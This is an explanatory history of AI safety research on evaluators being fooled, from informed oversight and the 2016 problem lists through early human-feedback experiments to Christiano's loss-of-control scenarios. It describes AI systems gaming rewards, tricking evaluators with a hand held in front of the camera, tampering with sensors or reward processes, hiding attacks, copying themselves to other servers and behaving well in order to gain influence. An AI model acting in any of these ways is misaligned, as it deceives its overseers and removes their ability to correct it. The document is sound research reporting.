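A small mathematical model makes the gap between A and B precise. It uses an oracle, an imaginary black box O that gives a fixed but random-looking output for any string of bits. Anyone can query O, but there is no way to work back from an output to its input.

A receives a 20-bit string x and has to find a string y for which O(y) begins with x. Each guess has a 1 in 2^20 chance of working, so an honest search takes about a million queries on average. B can check the answer with a single query by comparing the first 20 bits of O(y) with x.

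Now suppose the oracle has one regularity. If A picks any string z, writes x after it twice, and asks for O(zxx), the output always passes B's check. A can produce such an answer with a single query, but the people who set the task don't want it, just as the client doesn't want a copied picture.

B may be unable to catch A using the shortcut even if B knows about it. If z is 100 bits long, B would have to try up to 2^100 values to find out whether y came from the shortcut. That would take about 40 trillion years at a billion queries a second, so even a million times A's computing power would not be enough. If B could see the query A made, it would recognise the cheat at once.

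Since B can't tell the two kinds of answer apart, B must give them the same score. Suppose A can make up to 100,000 queries per task. The honest search succeeds about 9% of the time and the shortcut succeeds every time, so training will strongly favour the shortcut. B could refuse to reward either kind of answer, but then the honest search would go unrewarded too.

Arbital has a similar example about cat pictures. A might hide a coded message in the tiniest variations of colour, where an innocent picture would have random noise. Without the key, B can't distinguish the message from noise, so it has to give every cat picture the same score.

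A comment on the Arbital page points out that a Sudoku solver that has done well can prove it by showing the rest of the grid, but no short proof exists that a cat picture contains no message. If the picture does contain a message, there is a short proof of that, but the only agent that has the proof would lose by showing it. The comment concludes that B needs a way to elicit the arguments against an answer.

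### Paying for explanations

An obvious remedy is to make A write a report along with its answer, and to reward A with B's rating plus a bonus for how much the report helps B. For a picture, the report could list the existing works that the picture resembles.

*Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders's reply to Christiano, restated the flaw in this scheme, which goes wrong whenever a good explanation would lower B's rating of the action. Suppose, for example, that B rates A's original pictures 0.6, an undetected copy 0.9, and a copy 0 once B knows where it came from. B learns a great deal from a report that exposes a copy, so that report earns the full bonus. A report on an original picture adds little to what B would have assumed, so it earns a fifth of the bonus.

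| A's strategy | Bonus 0.5 | Bonus 1 | Bonus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy and keep quiet | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Copy and name the source | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Draw an original and report on it | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

If the bonus is small, A hides the copying, and if it is large, A copies in order to have something to confess. No bonus makes the original picture the best choice, because the bonus would have to be above 1.5 for the original to beat the silent copy and below 0.75 for it to beat the confessed one. With other numbers, a range of bonuses could work, but B would need to know the numbers to find that range, and they differ from task to task. The comment on Arbital makes the same objection to large bonuses. If A picks the action and also earns reward for information, it will pick actions that are rich in information.

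B could instead look at how A reached its answer. That is easy if A is built to look up one painting and copy it, since B can see which one. It is much harder if A memorised the painting during training and produces the copy from millions of numerical weights. Arbital adds that B would have to understand A's internal design, and would need a new method for each new design.

### Reward engineering

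Christiano treated informed oversight as one obstacle within a larger problem, which he called reward engineering. He took the name from the researcher Daniel Dewey. The problem is how to set a system's rewards so that its best strategy is to make good decisions, given an overseer who is smarter than the system and makes good decisions. To simplify the problem, he assumed the overseer could spend as long as necessary on each evaluation.

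He considered three approaches. The overseer can rate the system's behaviour directly, which is what human-feedback training does. The system can learn to imitate the overseer. Or the developers can watch the overseer act, infer the overseer's goals, and reward the system for achieving them.

The copied picture is a problem for all of these alternatives to direct rating. One way to train an imitator is to reward it whenever a second model mistakes its work for the overseer's, but a copy is as hard for the second model to detect as for a human judge. The second model can't look inside the imitator for evidence of copying either, because it isn't supposed to know whether the imitator or the overseer produced the work. Inferring the overseer's goals produces a learned function that rates behaviour, so it has the same problem as direct rating.

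Imitation also fails when the system is less able than the overseer. In Christiano's example, the overseer stacks blocks quickly and the tower stands 99% of the time. The system is clumsier and should stack slowly, but the overseer never demonstrates this. The system copies the fast method, and its tower always falls. Christiano thought direct rating was the most promising approach, provided someone could solve informed oversight.

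He hoped that a solution would also deal with evaluators' biases. An AI system might find an action that exploits one of the overseer's blind spots, but if the overseer could see how the system chose the action, the overseer could discount it. This works best against a system that exploits its evaluators knowingly. Other researchers later objected that training can produce behavior that exploits a blind spot without the system intending to, and then, as with the confident wrong date, the system has no plan to disclose.

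Another objection was that the overseer could refuse to reward anything they don't understand. Christiano answered that many useful actions work for reasons that are hard to find, so a system trained this way would lose out to systems trained less carefully. If overseers instead reward such actions because they seem to turn out well, the system can again earn reward by fooling them. For example, if a computer network's owner rewards a system for defending it whenever there seems to have been no attack, the system can earn its reward by stopping attacks or by hiding them. Whether informed oversight matters therefore depends partly on whether people will accept weaker AI systems in exchange for understanding what they do.

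### Why the 2016 authors wanted concrete problems

In June 2016 Christiano and five co-authors published a much more widely read list of problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), written by researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, set out five problems for people who build machine learning systems. Its subject was accidents, which it defined as unintended harmful behaviour that comes from poor design.

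Amodei and colleagues wanted to change a public debate about AI risk that centred on Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and on machines far beyond anything that existed. They argued that people could discuss accidents without such scenarios, and that relying on them led to imprecise speculation. Chris Olah (2016) announced the paper on Google's research blog in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, where he likewise called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" and described the paper's five problems as minor at the time but important for future systems.

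Dario Amodei explained his reasons at more length that August, in a podcast with Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. According to Conn's *Transcript* (2016), he found the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but said researchers should for now stick to the kind of system that people were building. He called his disagreement with them tactical. He wanted a feedback loop in which researchers suspect a problem, test for it, find that they were only partly right, and try again. He also thought the extreme scenarios were largely the same problems in a far more powerful system, so work on the small versions would help with the large ones.

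Amodei said the paper was received more warmly than he had expected. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who had publicly doubted the long-term risks, praised it, and Amodei thought this was because it gave sceptics something they could work on. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called the problems "very practical". Karnofsky (2016), in a post also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, recommended the paper on behalf of the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, to anyone wondering whether the risks of advanced AI were tractable. He disclosed that four of the authors were friends and technical advisers of the organisation.

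Researchers can only test for a failure that some existing system can commit. In 2016, game-playing programs already exploited glitches to raise their scores, but no program could forge a novel or model the person grading it. That may be why "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" does not include informed oversight among its five problems, even though Christiano had posed it three months earlier.

### What scalable oversight meant in 2016

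Amodei and colleagues illustrate all five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices. It might knock over a vase because that is the fastest route, or push a wet mop into an electrical socket while trying out ways to clean. It might learn to clean on a factory floor and then use the same harsh chemicals in an office. The other two problems, scalable oversight and reward hacking, are most closely related to the worry about fooled evaluators.

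"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes scalable oversight as the problem of getting an AI to respect parts of its objective that are "too expensive to be frequently evaluated during training". In its example, a cleaning robot should throw away sweet wrappers but put aside mobile phones. The robot could always get this right by asking everyone in the office about every object, but nobody would want a robot that did that, so it has to learn from a few questions which things people want to keep.

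The same holds for judging the finished work. The real objective might be how happy the user would be after spending a few hours examining the office. Nobody can do that after every training run, so developers use quicker signals, such as whether the user seems happy on walking in, or whether any dirt is visible. If the robot practises on 10,000 offices, inspecting each one for two hours would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of one person's working time. Glancing at each one for ten seconds would take about 28 hours.

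Their main proposal was semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its true reward only occasionally but has to do well all the time. It must learn which readily available signals predict the true reward, and when they stop doing so. They suggested starting with simple control tasks where the reward appears in a random 10% of attempts, then moving to Atari games in which the agent learns to rely on the on-screen score. In a harder variant, the agent could change the displayed score without changing the real one. They also proposed training a model on the available rewards to predict the missing ones, which is close to the reward model that came into use a year later.

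The proposal relies on the expensive evaluation being right. Amodei and colleagues say that a robot trained this way would not hide a mess under the rug, because the user's happy reaction would then no longer predict the detailed evaluation. This is plausible for a common trick if the developers inspect 100 of the 10,000 offices. A robot that uses the rug in one office out of five would be caught about 20 times. If it uses the rug in one office out of 200, there is a 61% chance that all 100 inspections miss it. And if it puts the mess where a two-hour inspection wouldn't find it, inspecting all 10,000 offices wouldn't help.

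That last case is an example of the informed oversight problem, because the overseer has plenty of time but lacks a fact that the robot has. In 2016, the term "scalable oversight" referred to the problem of how often people have time to check. Researchers later broadened it to include work that people can't judge well however long they look, and readers can easily mistake that later meaning for the paper's.

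### Who the cleaning robot deceives

The paper's best-known images come from its section on reward hacking. Most of the examples there are not about the robot trying to deceive people, though the images can easily give that impression.

| What the robot does | What it gets reward for | Who or what is misled |
|---|---|---|
| Closes its eyes | Seeing no messes | Its own sensors |
| Covers messes with something it can't see through | Seeing no messes | Its own sensors |
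| Hides when people are around | Having no messes that it knows of | Nobody, but people can't tell it about new kinds of mess |
| Pours bleach down the drain | Using up cleaning supplies | Anyone who relies on that measure |
| Hides a mess under the rug | The user's reaction | The user |

Only the rug example is a plain case of fooling the evaluator. Amodei and colleagues mention it in their discussion of scalable oversight, as something good oversight would prevent. The bleach example is close, since the robot pours bleach away to give the appearance of success, but it is gaming a measure that a designer chose carelessly. They use it to illustrate Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

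Amodei and colleagues also describe wireheading, in which an agent tampers with whatever computes its reward. They call it particularly worrying when a human is part of that process, because the agent then has an incentive "to coerce or harm them in order to get reward". The concern here is force rather than deception. Elsewhere they remark in passing that designers would like an agent to maximise reward without trying to manipulate human behaviour.

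Two of the defences suggested in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" come closer to the later worry. One is a trip wire, a deliberate weakness that only a misbehaving agent would exploit. The paper concedes that a capable enough agent might see through it and do less obvious harm instead. Such an agent would be behaving well because it suspected a test. The other defence replaces the fixed reward with a second agent that looks for cases the system rates highly and people rate poorly. The paper adds that this second agent must be more powerful than the system in "a somewhat subtle sense". Informed oversight suggests what the subtlety is, since a more powerful checker can still lack what the system knows.

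The paper contains the idea that people's quick reactions are a stand-in for what they want, that strong optimisation makes the two diverge, and that an agent may then hide things from people. It has no example of an evaluator who looks carefully and still gives too high a rating. It doesn't discuss training on human comparisons at any length, and it doesn't argue that rewarding human approval would teach systems to deceive or cause people to lose control of them. Readers who cite it for those claims are drawing on Christiano's other writing or on later work.

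By August, Amodei was already moving the example in that direction. In the conversation that Conn published, he compared the robot to a dishonest human cleaner who shoves the mess into a closet that the owner probably won't check. Unlike the robot that shuts its eyes, the cleaner has to guess where the owner will look.

### The fake sandwich

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of very advanced AI, published its own list in 2016. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues described eight problems, including informed oversight. They valued the June list but wanted to cover broader and less explored questions, and they set a stricter standard for solutions. They considered a solution unsatisfactory in the long run if it depended on the system not discovering some fact or not thinking of some strategy,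 such as the robot's use of the closet.

Their novel-writing plagiarist may be much less intelligent than its human judge, but it can reword an existing novel so that a text search finds no match, even though anyone who laid the two books side by side would see the theft. They conclude that some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, so it isn't enough for the judge to be smarter. They present this as a test of approval-directed agents, which only make sense if a smarter overseer with time to think can judge a simpler system.

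Taylor and colleagues also distinguish scalable oversight, which deals with expensive feedback, from informed oversight, which deals with systems that are complex and "potentially deceptive", even where feedback is inexpensive. The phrase "potentially deceptive" is missing from the June paper's account of oversight, and it shifts the problem from the expense of feedback to the behaviour of the system.

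They took up Christiano's idea of pairing each action with a report, and found a difficulty that arises before the question of bonuses. A novelist's report could list the books the novel borrowed from. That list would reveal plagiarism but not a coded message hidden in the text, and neither the list nor a search for codes would reveal a third offence that nobody had thought of. They didn't know what form of report would be open-ended enough to cover all three. They reviewed methods for showing which inputs influenced a model's decision, and judged that none yet dealt with a highly capable system that might manipulate its supervisors. A 2016 conference talk on the agenda, which later appeared as the Future of Life Institute's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, listed "Actions are hard to evaluate" first among its problems.

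The clearest example of a fooled evaluator in any of these lists comes from another of MIRI's eight problems, on how to give a system goals about the world rather than about its sensors. Suppose developers want a system that makes sure a person gets lunch. They put objects on a scale in front of a camera, and a human labels the readings from food as good and all others as bad. A person in the room might also press a button whenever there is food. The system then finds a way to make an object that has the right weight and looks like a sandwich from where the camera and the human are.

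In this setup the human is another sensor with a limited view of the room. The developers could add cameras, but Taylor and colleagues doubted that this would keep up with a highly capable system. They wanted the system to learn a goal that it couldn't achieve well by fooling every sensor at once. Labelled examples alone can't teach that goal, because a real sandwich and a good enough fake would get the same label. Yudkowsky, a co-author, had made much the same point about smiling faces in 2008. The camera version of the problem turned out to be the easiest to test, and within a year a simulated robot hand had learned a similar trick.

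## The first systems trained on human comparisons, 2017–2020

Until 2017 the worry about fooled evaluators rested on hypothetical examples. In June of that year, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published the first experiments big enough to produce a real case, although they had set out to test whether people could teach a machine, in a few hours, a behaviour that they could recognise but not program or demonstrate.

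### Teaching with short clips

The team used eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards, and seven old Atari games. Each task had an official score, which the team hid from the system during training, even blacking out the score display on the Atari screen. They could then compare a system taught by people with one that had learned directly from the score.

Most of the evaluators were contractors who knew nothing about the method. They watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one, taking three to five seconds on average. Meanwhile, the system kept training, with rewards from a reward model fitted to their choices so far. The team trained several versions of the reward model and asked evaluators to compare the pairs on which the versions disagreed most.

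With 700 comparisons from people, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the official score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons, and the results were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, training on people's comparisons worked better than training on the official score because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Q*bert the system never got past the first level, possibly because one-second clips of that game are hard to follow. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in wages, compared with $25 for computing.

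The team also taught behaviours that had no official score. Using about 900 comparisons, which took under an hour, they trained the one-legged robot to do backflips and land upright. OpenAI reported that a reward formula its researchers had spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant backflip.

The contractors' instructions told them to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". That is sensible because it stops people from guessing, but it also means that nothing outside the clip affects the reward. The team knew this, and removed the official robot scores' penalty for using too much force at the joints because a person watching a video can't see force.

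### The hand in front of the camera

OpenAI's announcement of the work described a failure that isn't in the paper. A simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, and human evaluators judged it from video. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding it. OpenAI gave this as an example of how the method can produce systems that "trick the evaluators".

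A flat picture has no depth, so a robot hand hovering in front of a ball looks much like one grasping it. Evaluators prefer either one to a hand waving in empty space. Suppose that early in training, 2% of the robot's attempts happen to put the hand in front of the ball and 0.1% are real grasps. If evaluators can't tell these apart, the reward model gives them the same score, and training multiplies both shares by the same amount. The robot ends up with twenty fake grasps for every real one, because fakes are easier to produce by chance.

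OpenAI fixed the problem without changing the training method, by adding thick white lines to the scene that helped the evaluators judge depth. To continue the example, suppose the lines let evaluators tell real grasps from fake ones, and real grasps now score 1.5 higher, the same gap as between the two answers to the bridge question. At a push of strength 4, training would multiply the ratio of real to fake grasps by about 400, and the robot would make twenty real grasps for every fake.

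The robot didn't need to know that anyone was watching. It received observations of its simulated world and a predicted reward, neither of which described an evaluator or what an evaluator could see. A computer program with the same blind spot would have produced the same behavior, and moving the camera would presumably have changed where the robot learned to hover.

The case is weak evidence. OpenAI described it in a few sentences and an animation, without saying how many people judged the robot, how many comparisons they made, or how often the trick appeared. It still became the standard example, probably because it is easy to understand and because the robot fooled people, whereas most known cases of reward hacking exploited a badly written score. It had also actually happened, unlike the example of the mess under the rug. But the word "trick" suggests that the robot meant to deceive people,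 and the experiment involved no such intent.

### Loopholes in Atari games

Christiano and colleagues reported a different failure in Pong, a table-tennis video game. When they collected all the comparisons before training instead of throughout it, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies that repeated the same moves. The early clips showed only beginners' play, so the reward model had learned only part of the goal. The team concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

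*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested this more directly on nine games. The systems started by imitating an expert player and then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play. In most runs, a program replaced the human evaluator and always preferred the clip with the higher game score. The systems beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games.

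Ibarz and colleagues then froze the reward models from successful runs and trained new systems against them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the actual game score collapsed. The simulated evaluator had never preferred a worse clip, so the loopholes came from the reward model's errors in copying its judgement. In ordinary training, where the reward model kept learning from new comparisons, the team saw no lasting exploitation. Once a system used a loophole often, clips of it came up for comparison and lost, and the reward model learned to score it lower.

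Human feedback produced clearly worse play than the simulated evaluator in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and better play only in Beamrider. In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The system therefore sometimes benefited from dropping the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit. Each clip lasted 1.7 seconds, so it could show the hit without the lost ball before it.

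The contractors kept answering throughout those runs, but this didn't help because they kept making the same mistake. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the official score doesn't penalise deaths, and the system became passive. They also preferred clips in which the system seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and some systems got stuck repeating those movements without making progress.

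Ibarz and colleagues estimated that contractors gave the wrong answer 5–10% of the time, and simulated random errors at that rate made little difference in most games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and few clips contain any, so each informative comparison matters more.

### Summaries that copied

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI moved the method from games to text. They used a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Evaluators from the labelling company Scale AI read four outputs at a time and picked the best.

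The method worked well for style. After training on 5,000 comparisons, the model wrote cheerful story continuations that evaluators preferred to the original model's 88% of the time, and vividly descriptive ones that they preferred 86% of the time.

Training models to summarise took 60,000 comparisons, and the results looked even better at first. Evaluators strongly preferred the models' summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit and of news articles to summaries written by people. But the models mostly copied, taking whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% of the time for news. The team found that using the first three sentences of the source as the summary beat the trained models.

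| Comparison | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model preferred to human-written summary | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences preferred to human-written summary | 97% | 89% |
| Trained model preferred to first three sentences | 45% | 40% |

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for the copying. The more favourable one is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. Evaluators had instructions to penalise made-up information but none to penalise copying. Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. The copying model was accurate on 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles. A model trained only to imitate human summaries was accurate on 8 and 19, and often swapped names or ran separate events together.

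The paper considered this explanation incomplete because it doesn't explain why evaluators preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Its other explanation was that evaluators saved time by mainly checking for copying, and the models learned to pass that check. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much quicker than checking whether a paraphrase is fair.

The authors also agreed with each other more often than with the evaluators they had hired. Two authors picked the same Reddit summary out of four about 60% of the time. For an author and a hired evaluator, the paper gives 46% in one place and 38% in another. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement.

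Whether this counts as fooling the evaluator is debatable. Nobody believed anything false, and the sentences that evaluators recognised as copied really were copied. But an evaluator who stopped there would miss that the sentence left out the article's main point, and would presumably have rated it lower after reading properly. The model exploited how the evaluators worked more than a gap in what they could see.

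Collecting comparisons throughout training, the remedy from the Atari work, made careless evaluation harder to catch. By the time Scale identified a careless evaluator, some of that person's answers had already shaped the reward. About two-thirds of the time, evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained this way to those from one trained on a single early batch, but these evaluators belonged to the same pool whose habits the model had learned. Ziegler and colleagues called testing a model on the people who trained it "perilous", because a good result shows only that the model has learned to please them.

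Another failure in the project came from a bug rather than from the evaluators. The bug reversed the sign of the reward and of the penalty that keeps the model's text natural. The team had told evaluators to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only that kind of text, in fluent English. The team was asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested that any evaluator should be able to stop a training run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

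### Better evaluators and harder pushing

A year later, much of the same team tried again and supervised the evaluators more closely. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries and used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. The researchers gave evaluators detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a chat room. Evaluators now worked in large batches, so the researchers had time to check the quality of their answers before using them.

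Evaluators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). These figures aren't comparable with those from 2019 because each choice was between two summaries, where guessing gives 50%.

The new models did more than copy. Evaluators preferred the smaller one's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only by imitation. They preferred the larger new model's summaries about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for their greater length.

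Results for the method of copying a text's first three sentences suggest that supervising evaluators mattered. In 2019 the method beat human-written summaries of Reddit posts 97% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. They had also filtered the posts, so better evaluators may not be the only reason for the change. On news articles, evaluators still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and the researchers mostly agreed when they checked. The evaluators' preference in 2019, which looked like a shortcut, may therefore have been partly a fair judgment of bad reference summaries.

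The most cited result came from a test of how optimizing against a reward model affects the quality of summaries. The team trained a series of models against the same reward model and varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a weaker penalty allowing more optimization. Evaluators then compared each model's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more, the reward model's predicted scores kept rising while human ratings fell, and eventually the two were negatively correlated.

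The formula from the bridge example shows how this can happen. Suppose one summary in a thousand has some odd feature that the reward model wrongly scores 3 points above everything else. At a push of strength 1, such summaries make up 2% of the output, which hardly matters if the rest have improved. At strength 2 they make up 29%, and at strength 4 over 99%. Stiennon and colleagues found one such bias, towards longer summaries. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

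The human evaluators in this experiment caught the problem. The result concerns reward models and gives little evidence about what happens when evaluators can't detect it.

### Leike's proposal to help the evaluator

In the same month as the Atari results, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind published *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a research plan for extending training with a reward model to much harder tasks. The plan depends on the assumptions that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

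Leike and colleagues admitted that the second assumption fails for some tasks, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer is as hard as finding it, and the bridge question is much the same. They thought the assumption would hold again if the user also asked for an explanation, because explanations are usually easier to judge. That works for a mathematical proof, but for the bridge question the system could invent a plausible source as easily as it invented the date.

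Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into two types. In reward gaming, the system exploits a mistake in the reward. In reward tampering, it interferes with the process that produces the reward, including the feedback from people. The robot hand fits gaming better, because it exploited what the evaluators couldn't see and didn't interfere with the process. Leike and colleagues thought a better reward model could solve gaming in principle, but they wrote that whether it would in practice was one of the biggest open questions about their approach and possibly its greatest weakness.

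Their main near-term remedy, taken from the Atari work, was to keep people giving feedback during training. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2019) pointed out a risk in this. They drew causal diagrams of the training process and looked for chains that run from a system's action, through something it should leave alone, to its reward. Continuous feedback creates such a chain, because an action can affect the person's feedback, which changes the reward function and so the later rewards. A capable system would then have the reason Christiano had described in 2014 to manipulate the person, and it might also stop them from giving feedback at all.

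The Atari systems would have gained practically nothing by planning to influence the contractors, even if they could have formed such a plan. Ibarz and colleagues' systems discounted future reward by 1% per step, so a reward 1,000 steps away counted for less than a twenty-thousandth of an immediate one, and the contractors' answers came in only about every 1.2 million steps.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks that people can't judge unaided. People first train a simple assistant on a task they can judge. The assistant then helps them judge a more capable system, which can help them judge the next. For example, when training a system to write fantasy novels, reading every draft would take far too long. Assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. People could train each assistant separately, because most educated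 readers can judge a plot summary.

This is a version of Christiano's earlier idea that one Arthur could help Hugh oversee the next. The list of things to check has to be complete, because training does not constrain any quality that nobody checks. Leike and colleagues suggested training one assistant to propose the list and another to point out what is missing. They left open whether errors build up from one level to the next. If each level had a 5% chance of introducing a serious error and nothing corrected it, a chain of ten levels would have about a 60% chance of being free of serious errors. Leike and colleagues hoped training could reduce errors along the way, for instance by using assistants that look for them.

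The plan helps most when the evaluator's problem is a lack of time. Leike and colleagues support their assumption with puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as finding a route that visits every point on a map once. The plagiarised picture from the informed oversight problem is easy to make but hard to check, and an assistant would struggle to check it too.

### Who noticed

None of the systems in these experiments, except perhaps the language models, could represent its evaluators as people with limited eyesight or patience. Even for their language model, Ziegler and colleagues did not need that ability to explain the copying. The model sometimes copied text before it was trained on human feedback, the copies were accurate, evaluators rewarded them, and training produced more. So the experiments support the part of the worry that requires no intent. Ordinary training can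 lead even a fairly simple system to exploit a consistent mistake by its evaluators.

These early systems are much weaker evidence for the more alarming part of the worry. None of them hid its behaviour from the researchers, resisted a correction or behaved better when someone was checking. Once developers had seen the problems, they could fix most of them easily by adding white lines, collecting new comparisons or writing better instructions.

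But checking the evaluators' judgements always required someone with a better view than they had. For Atari, the team could look up the official game score, which it had hidden from the system. For the 2019 summaries, the researchers read the outputs themselves and counted the copied sentences. For the robot hand, the check presumably came from someone who knew what a grasp should look like from the side. Stiennon and colleagues brought their evaluators' judgement close to their own, which helps only where the researchers' judgement is right.

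The recorded failures are also only the ones that somebody caught. A trick that fooled both the evaluators and the researchers would have counted as a success. That was unlikely in 2020, when anyone could check a summary by reading a short post. But Stiennon and colleagues expected mistakes to become harder to spot as systems improved, and said they were particularly interested in extending the method to tasks where people can't easily judge the output.

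## From grading errors to loss of control, 2018–2021

The contractors in 2017 could see the robots they judged and understood the tasks. In March 2018 Christiano asked what would happen once a system's actions became too complicated for anyone to follow. He concluded that training on human approval could then end with people losing control of the system. By the end of 2021, he and others had set out several versions of this argument. Some assume only that the system is very good at earning approval, while others assume that it has its own goals and earns approval to reach them.

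### The unaligned benchmark

Christiano called the system he described an unaligned benchmark, meaning a powerful and probably unsafe design that a safe one would have to compete with. He did not want anyone to build it, but he reasoned that if safe systems performed much worse, developers would give up on them and accept the risk of unsafe ones.

The benchmark has three parts, trained together. One model predicts what the system's cameras and other sensors will show after a given sequence of actions. A reward model learns from people's scores, much as in 2017, to rate the actions together with the predicted observations. A planner then searches for highly rated sequences, roughly as AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for Go and chess, searches for good moves. People keep scoring the sequences the system rates most promising.

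The argument assumes that people will stop understanding why a capable planner does what it does, and will then be able to judge its plans only by whether the predicted observations look good. It also assumes that the observations cover a small part of the world, and that it is easier to make them look good than to achieve good results. A system that controls what reaches the cameras can show anything without overcoming the obstacles to making the scene real. A strong enough search will therefore find plans that take control of the observations.

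Checking the actions wouldn't help much if nobody could understand them. Christiano imagined the system cooperating with an outside attacker who quietly corrupts a sensor, or putting a copy of itself on another server to arrange the corruption from there. As with Hugh's ratings, tampering that people miss would score higher than tampering they notice, so the search would favour it.

This goes further than the robot hand in front of the camera, a trick the robot stumbled on and training then reinforced. The benchmark's planner compares possible futures before it acts, and its predictions account for the tampering. Aiming for a high score is enough to lead it to tamper, even without hostility to people.

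Christiano considered two ways to fix the reward. People could reward the system for keeping them in control, but they can only tell whether they seem and feel in control. Or they could reward good outcomes directly, but for a powerful system that would mean judging the state of the whole world far into the future.

He also thought that the trained networks might end up with the wrong goals even if the reward were right, because many goals would produce good scores on the cases seen in training. He expected a mixture of somewhat wrong goals and a learned habit of appearing helpful because that earns reward. Finally, he thought the repairs could be dangerous. If the reward model overrates a bad outcome, people can correct it with more feedback, as they did for the Atari loopholes. But if the correction never quite works, developers may instead make it harder for the system to influence its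 own observations. Eventually they might have a system that can influence its observations only by physically overpowering them.

All this assumes a planner that can predict the real world well enough to find such plans. In 2018, such planners worked in board games, where the program has the exact rules and there is no camera to tamper with.

Two months later, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to help the evaluator. Two copies of a system argue against each other in front of a human judge, and the one that convinces the judge earns the reward. If one copy recommends Bali for a holiday, the other can object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first can answer that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge then has to settle only the point still in dispute. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than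 to refute a lie". In the paper's one experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them. But this judge was not a person, and neither debater could lie about a pixel. For the question about the small-town bridge, debate would help only if one side could produce the archive's record. Irving and colleagues worried that human judges might just side with what they already believed, and Leike and colleagues asked whether people could judge debaters who were better than them at persuasion and deception. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) later reported a gain in accuracy from training language models to debate.

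### Getting what people can measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano turned from a single system to a whole society. He thought the usual picture of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious machine takes its creators by surprise, was probably wrong, and he described two other scenarios.

The first starts from the difference between goals people can measure quickly and goals they can't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't proceed by trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals.

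Companies, governments and police forces would then use AI to pursue stand-ins for what people care about. Police would at first reduce complaints and make people feel safer by reducing crime, but later by hiding their failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating the public. Investors who tried to improve the world with their profits would end up surrounded by advisers who merely convinced them they were succeeding.

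Christiano's scenario involves the same mechanism that produces the confident wrong date for the bridge, but the evaluators are now customers, investors and voters. No AI system needs a secret plan. Christiano admitted that for a while the result would look much like ordinary lobbying, and that educated people would reasonably disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. He expected human reasoning to eventually become too weak, compared with the systems around it, to steer society at all.

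Ordinary manipulation leads to permanent loss of control only if human judgement falls behind. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people would probably also use capable AI to improve their own reasoning, and that he somewhat expected this problem to be solved by default. Christiano's own research aimed to help people use AI in this way, so the two differed mainly over how likely it was to happen without a special effort.

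### Systems that behave well to gain influence

Christiano's second story needs a stronger assumption about what training produces. Training searches through a huge number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. Once systems understand the world well enough, some of these behaviors might come from a system that seeks to expand its influence. Such a system would also score well, because good scores lead people to use it more widely and trust it with more.

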